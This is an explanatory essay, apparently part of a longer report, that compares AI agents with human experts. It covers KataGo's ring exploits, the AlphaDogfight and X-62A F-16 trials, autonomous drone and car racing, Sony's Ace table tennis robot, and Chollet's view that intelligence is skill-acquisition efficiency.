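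In small games, a solver can find each mistake an agent still makes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* trained agents with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and checked their moves in 60 complete games of Connect Four. The agents chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but every game contained at least one error, and the first usually came within the first two moves. They found a best move in 33 of 56 positions reached by random play.

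The agents did worse at Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. When a winning move existed on a 10 by 11 board, the agents found one less than half the time. In sample games on square boards, they never missed one, although the rules are the same.

The developers then added the solver's answers to the training. In Connect Four, this raised the share of best moves to 84.9%, but the agents still played no perfect games. On the 10 by 11 Chomp board, the agents now played all 60 games perfectly from the normal starting position, but they still missed the right move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play.

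These are small games and small agents, and the paper doesn't claim that its results extend to others. A program can also play imperfectly without being easy to exploit. It can make many tiny errors that no human could exploit, or, like KataGo, a single large one that anybody can learn to provoke.

### Missing understanding or a repairable defect

Some people take these failures as a sign that the programs never understood the game. An amateur who has once lost a ring of stones will watch for rings of every shape. KataGo trained on many examples and then lost to slightly different rings, as did a program with another type of network. On this view, the program has learned a huge number of patterns that usually give the right answer, but not the simple idea that a ring of stones is as easy to capture as any other group. If so, its wins are weaker evidence that it can cope with new situations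 than a human champion's wins would be.

The alternative is to treat the ring as a bug. Training defended against each known attack with little computing, and new attacks became harder to find. Wang and colleagues used 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to train the original attacker. After the first defence, they used another 1,155 and reached only half the previous win rate. They think much more of this training could plausibly make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a faster way to generate attacks could make the defence much more thorough.

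People have blind spots too. When TD-Gammon showed experts a better opening move, nobody concluded that they had never understood backgammon.

The two views differ most clearly over how training on some rings should affect play against others. If the program has learned the general idea, a defence against a few shapes should protect it against unfamiliar ones, and each new attack should require much more computing than the last. Experiments up to 2024 mostly showed the opposite. After nine rounds of such training, a new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing still won 81% of its games at 512 visits. But the same attacker won only 4% at 4,096 visits, as people who see a repairable defect would expect. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes.

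One suggested change is to let the program keep learning while others attack it. A person who falls for a trick can ask a friend about it and avoid it the next day. KataGo's network stayed the same between games, so Pelrine could keep using the same trick.

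## The simulated dogfights of 2020 and the flights that followed

An air combat program trains only in a simulation of flight, whereas a Go program trains on the same game that people play. In August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, won the AlphaDogfight contest 5–0, flying a simulated F-16 against a US Air Force pilot. Learned agents have since flown an actual F-16, so the case also shows how long it can take to get from a simulated win to real flight.

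### Eight teams in a simulator

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). ACE is meant to build pilots' trust in software that handles close combat while they direct the wider battle. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes how eight teams, ranging from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, developed their agents in less than a year.

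The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's own account. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought the laboratory's agents, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to one that had learned through self-play. The third trial took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second. The best four played knockout rounds on the third day, and the winner then faced a human pilot.

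Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, set out the rules. Two F-16s fought one on one for up to five minutes. Neither fired a bullet. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone, 2 degrees across, that extended from the attacker's nose. The damage per second depended on the distance d in feet:

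D = (3000 − d) / 2500

An attacker did damage twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750, and none at 3,000. The cone in which it could do damage was only about 17 feet wide at its near limit and 105 feet at its far limit, so the rules rewarded a close approach and very steady aim. A fighter lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a limit known as the hard deck.

### How Heron's agent learned to fight

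Heron's agent, Falco, trained for about five weeks in total and learned from at least 4 billion examples, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. It learned which control movements led to rewards, without trying to predict where either aircraft would go. It practised against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credits this variety for Falco's ability to beat every kind of opponent it met.

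Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times a second. Bell thinks the slower rate helped, because each adjustment had to suit the next few seconds of flight. As a result, Falco flew more smoothly and kept its opponents inside the narrow cone for longer.

Lockheed Martin's agent also used reinforcement learning, but its developers split the work among four policies. One maneuvered to get behind the opponent, two specialized in shooting, and the fourth chose among them ten times a second. The agent reached the final, where it lost to Falco by 16 kills to 4 in 20 fights.

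Pope and colleagues attribute the defeat partly to their training method. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last long enough for the agent to practise shooting and evading. They suspect that this taught it to pass up chances to do immediate damage for a better position later, which hurt it in the final. It broke off its attacks inside 800 feet, while Falco kept attacking. The Lockheed agent scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from further away, so each did less damage.

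### Five fights against Banger

The human pilot, known only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard and a recent graduate of the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. On 20 August, he and Falco fought five times from neutral starting positions at different altitudes. Fortune (2020) reported that Falco won every round in under two minutes.

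Pilots usually try to get behind an opponent. Falco instead turned hard from the start and attacked head-on, accurately enough to win most of the fights at the first pass. Banger began with standard Air Force tactics and then tried to adapt. He lasted longer each round but never hit Falco.

In the fifth fight, he changed his approach more radically. DeMay and colleagues say that he survived the early passes by manoeuvring aggressively out of the plane the aircraft were turning in. He also took the fight down towards the hard deck. Bell told Aviation Week that in earlier trials, Heron's agents had flown into that limit in almost half of the situations where they were defending. Heron had worked on the problem before August, and Falco stayed above the limit and won.

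Banger was looking for a repeatable weakness, as MaNa had done against AlphaStar, but he had only four short fights to study his opponent. The organizers didn't let the agents learn during the event, so any weakness he found would have remained in the next fight. Nobody knows what he could have found in a week. Five wins also leave a lower limit of 48% on Falco's win rate, and all five were against the same pilot.

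Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues. They don't name the pilot, who may be the same one Falco beat. Falco was clearly stronger than Lockheed's agent, yet both beat a human 5–0. Either both were far better than an expert pilot, or the conditions gave any competent agent a large advantage.

### What the conditions did to the result

Both agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of the other aircraft, without the errors of a real sensor. Banger had to follow his opponent by eye through a virtual-reality headset, although an icon pointed towards it when it was out of view and a red flash warned him when he was taking damage. Exact data is a great help with a cone this narrow, because aiming a little more than one degree off centre means a miss.

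Falco could also ignore rules that human pilots follow in training. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire guns at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 is head-on. The simulation didn't enforce either limit, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran ACE, said both aircraft routinely broke them. But Banger said years of training had made him uncomfortable with such close passes and head-on shots, and that Falco exploited this.

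These rules arguably don't apply in war, where a machine that takes a shot people avoid out of habit may have found a better tactic. But the Center for Public Integrity points out that the distance limit has a practical purpose, because a pilot who destroys an opponent at very close range may fly into the debris. The simulated fight ended when one side's health reached zero, so the winner never had to survive the wreckage. In the tournament final, Falco also tended to finish its head-on exchanges with little health left. Such wins would be worth less to an air force than they were in the tournament.

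Some omissions favoured Banger. The simulated aircraft made turns at nine times the force of gravity, which exhaust a real pilot, but he sat in a chair and felt none of it. But the equipment probably put him at a disadvantage. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other agents, notes that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

Accounts differ on whether Falco could have flown the same way in a real F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2020 that Falco stayed within the aircraft's limits. In Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later ran ACE, said the earlier simulations had no rules to stop agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Falco could have stayed within those limits without such rules, but nobody has published flight data that would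 show whether it did. Javorsek told reporters after the match, in remarks quoted by Verdict, that Falco might have latched onto a "weird digital artefact".

Falco's flying still impressed experts. A Navy squadron commander who reviewed the match for The War Zone, a defence news site, praised its efficient use of energy, sustained high-performance turns and head-on shooting. An agent with exact data about its opponent still has to learn to manage speed and height. Banger said he would lack integrity if he denied trusting Falco's fine control and ability to score kills.

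The match covered only a small part of air combat. Each side had one aircraft, armed only with a gun and without radar. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes combat beyond visual range as the main type today, because of better weapons and sensors. DARPA had chosen dogfighting partly because its rules make it easy to learn. Tim Grayson, who directed the office responsible, called dogfighting a closed-world problem and said machines were still far from handling the strategic side of battle.

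### Putting the agents in a real F-16

Pope and colleagues found that the same network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one millionth, but they accumulated over 50 decisions a second and sometimes turned a win in a simulated fight into a loss. The team solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. A real aircraft differs from its simulator in many more ways, which can't be fixed by rounding.

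ACE planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. For the last stage, it used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. *The War Zone*'s "AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air" explains that the agents sent the jet commands as if they were controlling the simulated model. Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take over.

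DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that learned agents first flew the X-62A in early December 2022. The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were simulated. Hefron told DefenseScoop that the team had no major problems but did see some differences from the simulation.

The programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the test team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting. That distance was still four times the minimum set by the training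 rules, a minimum that the simulated aircraft had routinely ignored.

To move the agents from simulator to aircraft, developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software and reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the test periods. They limited how the agents could fly and added protection against collisions with the ground and other aircraft. The agents had to follow combat training rules and keep their lines of fire clear. The test pilots never had to take control for safety during the dogfights, and the programme reported no violations of the training rules.

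These changes made the flights a different task from the contest Falco had won. Agents that obeyed the training rules couldn't rely on very close passes or head-on gunfire, so their developers had to find out whether the agents could fight well without the tactics that had worked best in 2020.

Researchers have also tested ways to make such limits independent of the pilot or agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a safety filter on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter uses control barrier functions. Such a function gives the aircraft's current state a number h, which is positive when the aircraft is safe, such as its height above a minimum altitude. The usual condition is:

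dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, so h may fall quickly when the aircraft is far from the limit but only slowly when it is close. The filter changes any command that would break this condition. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying in these tests, so the results don't show that the filter works with a learned agent. But the method requires no information about how the agent chose its command, which is useful when nobody can fully explain the choice.

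### The missing scores

The United States announced the dogfights in April 2024 but did not say who had won. Officials withheld the win–loss ratio, citing "national security reasons" (Defense One, 2024). Hefron said that the agents had performed well and that the main purpose had been to show they could fly safely. The public record therefore supports the claim that the agents can safely control a fighter near another aircraft, but not that they can beat human pilots in the air.

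In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he had seen DARPA work in which the AI won routinely "with the way they structured the test". He didn't say how the test was structured, how many fights there were or who the opponents were, and he didn't make clear whether he meant real flights. He attributed the AI's advantage to speed, saying a pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and an AI takes a microsecond. But Falco won in 2020 while adjusting its controls only every tenth of a second, so an agent doesn't need such an extreme speed advantage to win.

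Shield AI bought Heron in 2021. Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent won 99.9% of its engagements. Without knowing the opponents and conditions, a reader can't compare that figure with Falco's five wins, let alone treat it as evidence about real combat.

Kendall flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft flew against a human pilot. Kendall's willingness to go shows how confident officials were in the safety system, but one flight with a safety pilot adds little to what is known about the AI's combat skill.

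### Other aircraft and harder conditions

The X-62A flights also left out much of real air combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft had no integrated real-world sensors and did not face contested environments or uncooperative opponents. A follow-on programme called AIR plans to study fights among several aircraft in which information is incomplete and uncertain. Another, VENOM, is converting six more F-16s for tests of autonomous flight.

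Chinese researchers claimed in 2023 that an agent flying a small real drone had won a dogfight against another that a person controlled from the ground. Tests with small drones cost less than tests with crewed aircraft and put no pilot at risk. But a person on the ground lacks the view and physical sensations of a pilot on board.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an agent from the German company Helsing on a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025, with a safety pilot aboard. The flights covered combat beyond visual range, and one used a real Gripen D as the opponent. They were closer to typical modern air combat than a guns-only dogfight is, but a test against a cooperating aircraft is still far from a fight with an enemy who jams sensors and fires missiles.

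### From a simulated win to operational use

The following table shows the time from Falco's win to later stages. The stages involve different agents and countries, so the dates don't trace the progress of one system.

| Date | Stage | Time since Falco's win |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2020 | Falco beats Banger in a simulator | None |
| Early December 2022 | Learned agents fly the X-62A | 2 years 3 months |
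| September 2023 | The X-62A flies against a crewed F-16 | 3 years 1 month |
| May–June 2025 | Helsing's agent flies a Gripen E | 4 years 9 months |
| By 2028, as planned in 2024 | First aircraft of a large uncrewed US fleet in operation | About 7 to 8 years |
| About 2030, as estimated in 2020 | An agent in a combat F-15 or F-16 | About 10 years |

Strauss (2024) reports that the planned uncrewed fleet would eventually include more than 1,000 aircraft. As of October 2026, more than six years after Banger's match, the 2028 target is still in the future. Meeting it wouldn't necessarily put a successor to Falco into combat, because an uncrewed aircraft can enter service in a much more limited role. Officials also say that people will always oversee the use of weapons.

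The ten-year figure comes from Javorsek, who said in 2020 that even a perfect, finished system would take about that long to reach a combat F-15 or F-16. He expected uncrewed aircraft to use the technology first.

Certification is one obstacle to deploying learned agents in combat aircraft. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for systems that keep an aircraft in flight. Money and equipment are also obstacles. Engineers had to modify the X-62A before an agent could fly it, and the larger uncrewed fleet will cost billions of dollars. General Atomics flew a prototype for that fleet, the XQ-67A, in February 2024, but building a new aircraft doesn't solve the problem of approving an agent to fight with it.

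The agents improved much faster. At the first trial in November 2019, many could barely fly, but nine months later two of them had won every fight against expert pilots. Once the X-62A was ready, engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that one team trained a new type of network and flew it live within six months.

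But approval and budgets explain only part of the delay. The agents behaved differently in the air, and they still needed ways to handle poor sensor data and uncooperative opponents. The published results don't show how close anyone is to solving these technical problems. The 27 months between the simulated win and the first flight include time spent preparing the aircraft, so they are better read as an upper limit on how long that particular transfer took.

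Anyone forecasting when learned agents will change air warfare has to include the whole delay, whatever its cause. But the date an air force puts the agents into service is a poor guide to how fast they are improving, because a slow approval process could hide rapid progress, and a government that accepted more risk could field a weaker agent sooner. Win rates under fixed flight conditions would be much more informative, but the United States has kept those from its 2023 dogfights secret.

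## Contests on real race courses and table tennis tables

Drone races and table tennis matches have public results, unlike the X-62A's dogfights. These contests give a much better picture of sim-to-real transfer, which means getting an agent trained in a simulator to perform with physical equipment.

### What a simulator leaves out

Gran Turismo Sophy raced in the same software it had trained in, but a drone or robot arm has to work with sensors that make errors. A fast drone's camera produces blurred images, so the software loses track of landmarks and its estimate of the drone's position drifts. Every reaction also comes late. At 100 km/h, a drone travels more than a metre in the 40 milliseconds that a good system needs to respond, and race gates can be only 1.5 metres wide.

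The equipment changes too. The same motor command produces less thrust as the battery drains. Brakes fail, and a bad crash can end a race.

Developers can simulate some of this, but never exactly. Air resistance is especially hard to calculate from basic physics. Training can increase the effect of a small error, because the agent learns whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including manoeuvres that work only because the simulator is wrong.

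### How Swift learned to race

Swift is an autonomous racing drone developed mainly at the University of Zurich. In drone racing, human pilots fly by watching video from a camera on the drone. At a 2019 competition for autonomous drones, the best two teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) explains how Swift closed the gap.

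They began with a simulator that combined standard equations for the drone's body and propellers with a formula for air resistance that they had fitted to real flights on the race course. It also modeled the draining battery and the small controller that turns commands into motor speeds.

They then trained a policy with reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy received the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate and its own last command. It chose a total thrust and three rates of rotation. Its reward was:

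r = λ(d(t−1) − d(t)) + r(view) + r(smooth) − r(crash)

Here d is the distance to the centre of the next gate, so the first term rewards progress, and λ sets its weight. The second rewards keeping the gate in the camera's view, which makes the position estimate more accurate. The third discourages jerky commands, and the last penalises crashing. Training ran for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

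Next, the team flew this policy on the real course for three runs, about 50 seconds in all. A motion-capture system of external cameras gave the drone its exact position, while the team recorded the position the onboard sensors would have estimated and the drone's actual acceleration. The team then compared the estimated positions with the true ones, and the actual accelerations with the simulator's predictions, to get two sets of errors.

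The sensor errors varied randomly from run to run, so the team modelled them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can keep generating new examples of plausible drift. The errors in acceleration were mostly repeatable, so the simulator corrected its prediction using the five most similar recorded moments. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator and then raced using only onboard sensors.

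A second round of corrections changed lap times by only about 0.02 seconds, so 50 seconds of real flight had been enough for this course. To see how much the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues tested three alternatives in simulation, including an agent trained with random variations in sensing and flight. None completed a lap once the test included realistic errors. The test partly favoured Swift, as the researchers acknowledge, because the sensor errors came from the same model that Swift had trained on. When they gave the alternatives that sensor-error model, all of them improved, but only Swift reliably finished the course.

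### Fifteen wins in 25 races

According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, Swift raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich. The course had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. The pilots had a week to practise and flew drones with the same weight, shape and motors as Swift.

| Opponent | Title | Swift's wins | Races |
|---|---|---|---|
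| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 | 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 4 | 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss national champion | 6 | 9 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 39% to 79% for its win rate. If Swift and its opponents were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 races about 21% of the time, so the races don't show that it was better at winning.

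The evidence that Swift was faster is stronger. Its best race was half a second quicker than any human's, and over hundreds of laps its times were lower on average and more consistent. Only two of its ten losses came from being slower. In four others it hit a gate, and in four it collided with its opponent, which it couldn't perceive. It flew at full speed whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead would slow down to avoid a crash.

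Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and left the start 120 milliseconds earlier. It also had sensors that measured its acceleration, which the pilots couldn't feel from the ground. The pilots had better cameras, which took 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

The human pilots were also much more robust than Swift. A human could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still flew, but Swift had never trained to recover from a crash. A change in the lighting could make its vision fail. It also depended on motion-capture data from the course, which a visiting team at a competition wouldn't normally have.

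*On Your Own* (2025) describes a later racing drone developed without such data. It beat professional pilots in an arena equipped for motion capture, but was only "competitive" against a champion in an arena without that equipment.

### Drones against pilots in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) raced drones from different teams on a course that the organizers controlled. ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise* reports that 14 teams qualified for the finals week in April 2025. Bahnam and colleagues explain that the organizers allowed no external positioning system, so the drones had to find their own way around 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long.

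MAVLab, a group at Delft University of Technology, won. According to the Daily Tribune's *AI Drone Defeats Human Pilots in $1M Abu Dhabi Racing League Showdown*, their drone flew two laps of the 170-metre course in 17 seconds, an average of about 72 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's drone, which finished on the podium in several events but reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the same time trial. One team's result is therefore a poor guide to what most developers could do at the time.

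MAVLab's drone then raced human pilots in three knockout rounds. It won the first two, and neither side finished the final. The European Space Agency, whose laboratory did early work on the drone's AI, calls this the first time an autonomous drone beat human champions in an international competition (ESA, 2025). The Daily Tribune goes further and says the drone "decisively outperformed" professionals. Even if the drone had won all three races, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would extend down to 29%.

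At the next championship, on 21 and 22 January 2026, the human world champion MinChan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. The drone had set the fastest lap by any autonomous entrant, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

Khaleej Times reports that Kim often let the drone lead early and flew clean laps behind it until it made a mistake. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi said Kim had also fallen but, unlike the drone, could get going again. She said unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by nearby drones also caused trouble. Swift had two of these weaknesses in 2022, including the inability to recover from a crash, which still decided a championship three and a half years later.

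Neither the 5–4 human win nor the machine's win in 2025 proves which side is better. Based on the 5–4 score, the exact 95% confidence interval for the drone's win rate is 14% to 79%.

Flying near other drones was harder still. When four autonomous drones raced together at the same event, two hit gates almost immediately, a third flew off course and only one finished. Developers can train agents for this by racing them against each other. The Zurich agents that were ahead in all five of their duels with a human pilot in 2026 had learned this way.

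### Driverless cars against a Formula 1 driver

A2RL also races driverless single-seater cars. Their software can combine trained networks with hand-written planning, so a fast lap doesn't by itself measure progress in machine learning. The human benchmark is Daniil Kvyat, who drove in Formula 1 between 2014 and 2020.

In 2024, Kvyat beat an autonomous car at Abu Dhabi's Yas Marina circuit by about ten seconds, according to GPblog's *Ex-F1 driver faced off against AI car in man vs machine challenge*. A second contest was planned for Suzuka in Japan, but the car crashed during its warm-up.

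In November 2025, Kvyat returned to Yas Marina to chase a car from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that had a ten-second head start. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside A2RL’s milestone finale. The moment autonomous racing became a true sport* says the car stayed ahead for ten laps and finished less than a second in front. GPblog explains that the run was an exhibition and Kvyat was never going to overtake, though GPFans' *Former F1 star BEATEN by AI rival in race on Abu Dhabi* reported it as a defeat.

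The lap times are more informative. TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* gives Kvyat's best lap as 57.57 seconds and the car's as 59.1, so the car was about 2.7% slower. At that pace, Kvyat would have closed a ten-second gap in less than seven laps.

Auto.cz's *Stroje dotahují závodníky v časech na kolo. Něco jim však chybí* puts the 2024 gap at ten seconds per lap, which would mean the cars closed most of it in a year. It also reports that the cars are still too cautious when racing side by side. A human can take the best line through a corner because the car will give way to avoid a collision.

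The cars had more problems on a new circuit. At Imola in Italy in 2026, five teams had ten days of testing and a digital version of the track to practise on. *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* reports that TUM's car retired with a brake fault. Two others collided at high speed. Only two cars finished, according to Martins (2026) in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros*. No human raced against them, but Maher (2026), in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*, says the cars were a few seconds slower than human drivers.

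### Ace's first official matches

In table tennis, every shot depends on the opponent's last one, whereas a racing drone can compete without detecting its opponent. Sony AI began work on its table tennis robot, Ace, in 2020. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes the robot as an arm with eight joints that tracks the ball with nine ordinary cameras and measures its spin with three other sensors. Ace reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players.

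Ace learned its shots through reinforcement learning in simulation. As with Swift, a second network evaluated the policy's choices during training, using exact information that the policy didn't receive. Unlike Swift, Ace needed no further training to correct for real-world errors before it played. Its developers relied instead on an accurate model of the ball and an arm built to respond predictably.

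In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, each with more than ten years' experience and about 20 hours of training a week. Notebookcheck reports that Ace won three of the five matches and seven of the 13 games. It lost both matches against professionals from Japan's T.League but took one game. Licensed umpires officiated, and Sony published the results in *Nature* a year later.

Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien (2026), in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*, that the team kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete. He said it would be easy to build a robot that won simply by hitting the ball faster than anyone could return it. But the robotics pioneer John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, accused Sony of "sledgehammer techniques" and said the cameras alone leave a two-eyed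 human little chance.

The limits make it unlikely that Ace won through sheer power, but they don't cover what it could see or how quickly it could respond. Sony itself also decided what counted as comparable.

### Seven professionals beaten

In December 2025, Ace beat both of its elite opponents and one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) calls the latter Ace's first "game" win against a professional, but "game" must mean match here, because Ace had already won a game against one in April.

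Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight more professionals in best-of-three matches and won at least one match against seven of them. The table gives Ace's score first. The individual results add up to 17 wins in 24 matches and 37 wins in 53 games.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches | Games | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's 5 | 2–0 | 4–0 | Yes |
| Kihara | Women's 13 | 3–0 | 6–1 | Yes |
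| Shiomi (two sessions) | Women's 32 | 5–1 | 11–3 | No |
| Nagao | Women's 195 | 3–0 | 6–0 | No |
| Ryuzaki | Men's 99 | 1–2 | 3–4 | Yes |
| Okano | Men's 179 | 2–0 | 4–0 | No |
| Igarashi | Men's 211 | 1–1 | 3–2 | Yes |
| Ono | Men's 296 | 0–3 | 0–6 | No |

Ace's 17–7 record combines 13 wins in 14 matches against women with only four wins in ten against men. Each group had just four players, but Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, gave a similar assessment after losing to Ace. She thought it could rank in the women's top ten and around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Even 50th looks too high, since Ace lost six of its ten matches against men who had never ranked above 99th.

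Sony AI's claim that Ace can consistently outperform professionals is fair for the women it played but not for the men. Calling the players "ranked" can also mislead. Hirano's best ranking dates from 2017, and she was 31st in April 2026. Three of the seven players Ace beat had no current ranking.

Sony arranged the matches with players who volunteered, so Ace's opponents were not chosen by a tournament draw. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, but Ace did about as well in those (10–4) as in the others (7–3). Sony says all the matches followed official rules, but four games ended 11–10, and the international rules require a two-point lead.

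All eight were playing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to find a weakness. Hirano said she couldn't use her usual mind games because a robot doesn't get discouraged or overconfident. If the published scores are in order, Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two, so he may have worked out how to beat Ace. But Shiomi won one of four matches in her first session and lost both in her second. Giving players a week to prepare, as Swift's opponents had, would be a better test.

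### What Ace gained in a year

Ace lost both of its matches against professionals in April 2025 and won 17 of 24 a year later. The scores alone are weak evidence of improvement, because a player who wins 17 matches in 24 would still lose two in a row about 9% of the time. The opponents were also different, and Sony has not reported any professional playing both versions.

Physical measurements make the improvement much more convincing. The 2026 robot hit the ball faster and with more spin than the 2025 robot. Its shots were about as fast as those of the professionals, who could still produce far more spin.

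Some of that came from better hardware. Engineers fitted stronger motors to two joints and took more than 4 kg off the robot, which let it accelerate faster and play more aggressive shots. They also cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

The software changed at the same time. The new policy network was about twice the size of the old ones, and Sony added a reward that trained Ace to move into position before the ball arrived. Sony also searched for serves that would still work if the ball toss varied, so fewer failed on the real table. Sony AI says most of the improvement came from retraining, not redesign. That may be right, but nobody has published a test of the new software on the old arm, so we can't use the year's gain to measure progress in AI alone.

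Sony had already spent five years getting Ace to elite level, and its last year of work built on finished cameras, a finished arm and a working simulator. So a team starting from nothing shouldn't expect to reach professional level in a year.

Further progress also depends on human opponents. Strong players hit shots that the simulator has never modelled correctly, and Sony needs recordings of those shots to improve it. The team didn't discover that its model exaggerated air resistance on fast balls until players began to smash harder. Peter Dürr, Ace's lead engineer, told Sony AI that some smashes land on the table in simulation but still fly too far in reality. Swift needed less than a minute of extra flight to correct its simulator for one course, but Ace needs new matches against better players each time it improves, and there are fewer such players at each higher level.

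## Whether a win in one game carries over to other tasks

A person who can beat table tennis professionals could probably learn to play decent badminton within weeks. Sony's Ace would need a new simulator, new training and perhaps a new arm before it could return a shuttlecock. Table tennis match scores don't measure this difference, because the two may be equally good at table tennis.

### Skill and how a system acquires it

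In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from skill-acquisition efficiency, which is high when a system becomes good at new tasks with little experience and little built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as this efficiency.

People usually treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence, and Chollet thinks they are right about human players. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with general abilities that would also help with other subjects. Developers can instead bring a program to the same level by writing in expert knowledge, as Deep Blue's builders did, or by having it play millions of games. Chollet says that unlimited data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" any level of skill.

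Suppose one system needs 1,000 games to reach expert level at a board game and another needs 10 million. Once both have trained, they draw a match 5–5, so we can't tell from the score which one learns faster. If each then gets 1,000 practice games at a new board game, the fast learner will probably play it well, while the slow one will still be making nearly random moves.

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, no single task can demonstrate it unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks. Some AI researchers complain that critics call chess a test of intelligence until a machine wins, then decide that it isn't one. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the program's intelligence with that of the people who built it.

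*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the definition covers everything people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Forecasters have a more practical objection. If developers can easily train machines to be skilled at most kinds of work, those machines will have a large effect however inefficiently they learn. Chollet himself accepts a task score as the right measure when that task is all the developers want from the system. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how easily machines can practice each kind of work. Practice was easy to provide for Swift, the racing drone, which trained mostly in simulation, but it is hard to provide for Ace, which now needs matches against stronger players.

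### How much practice machines and experts had

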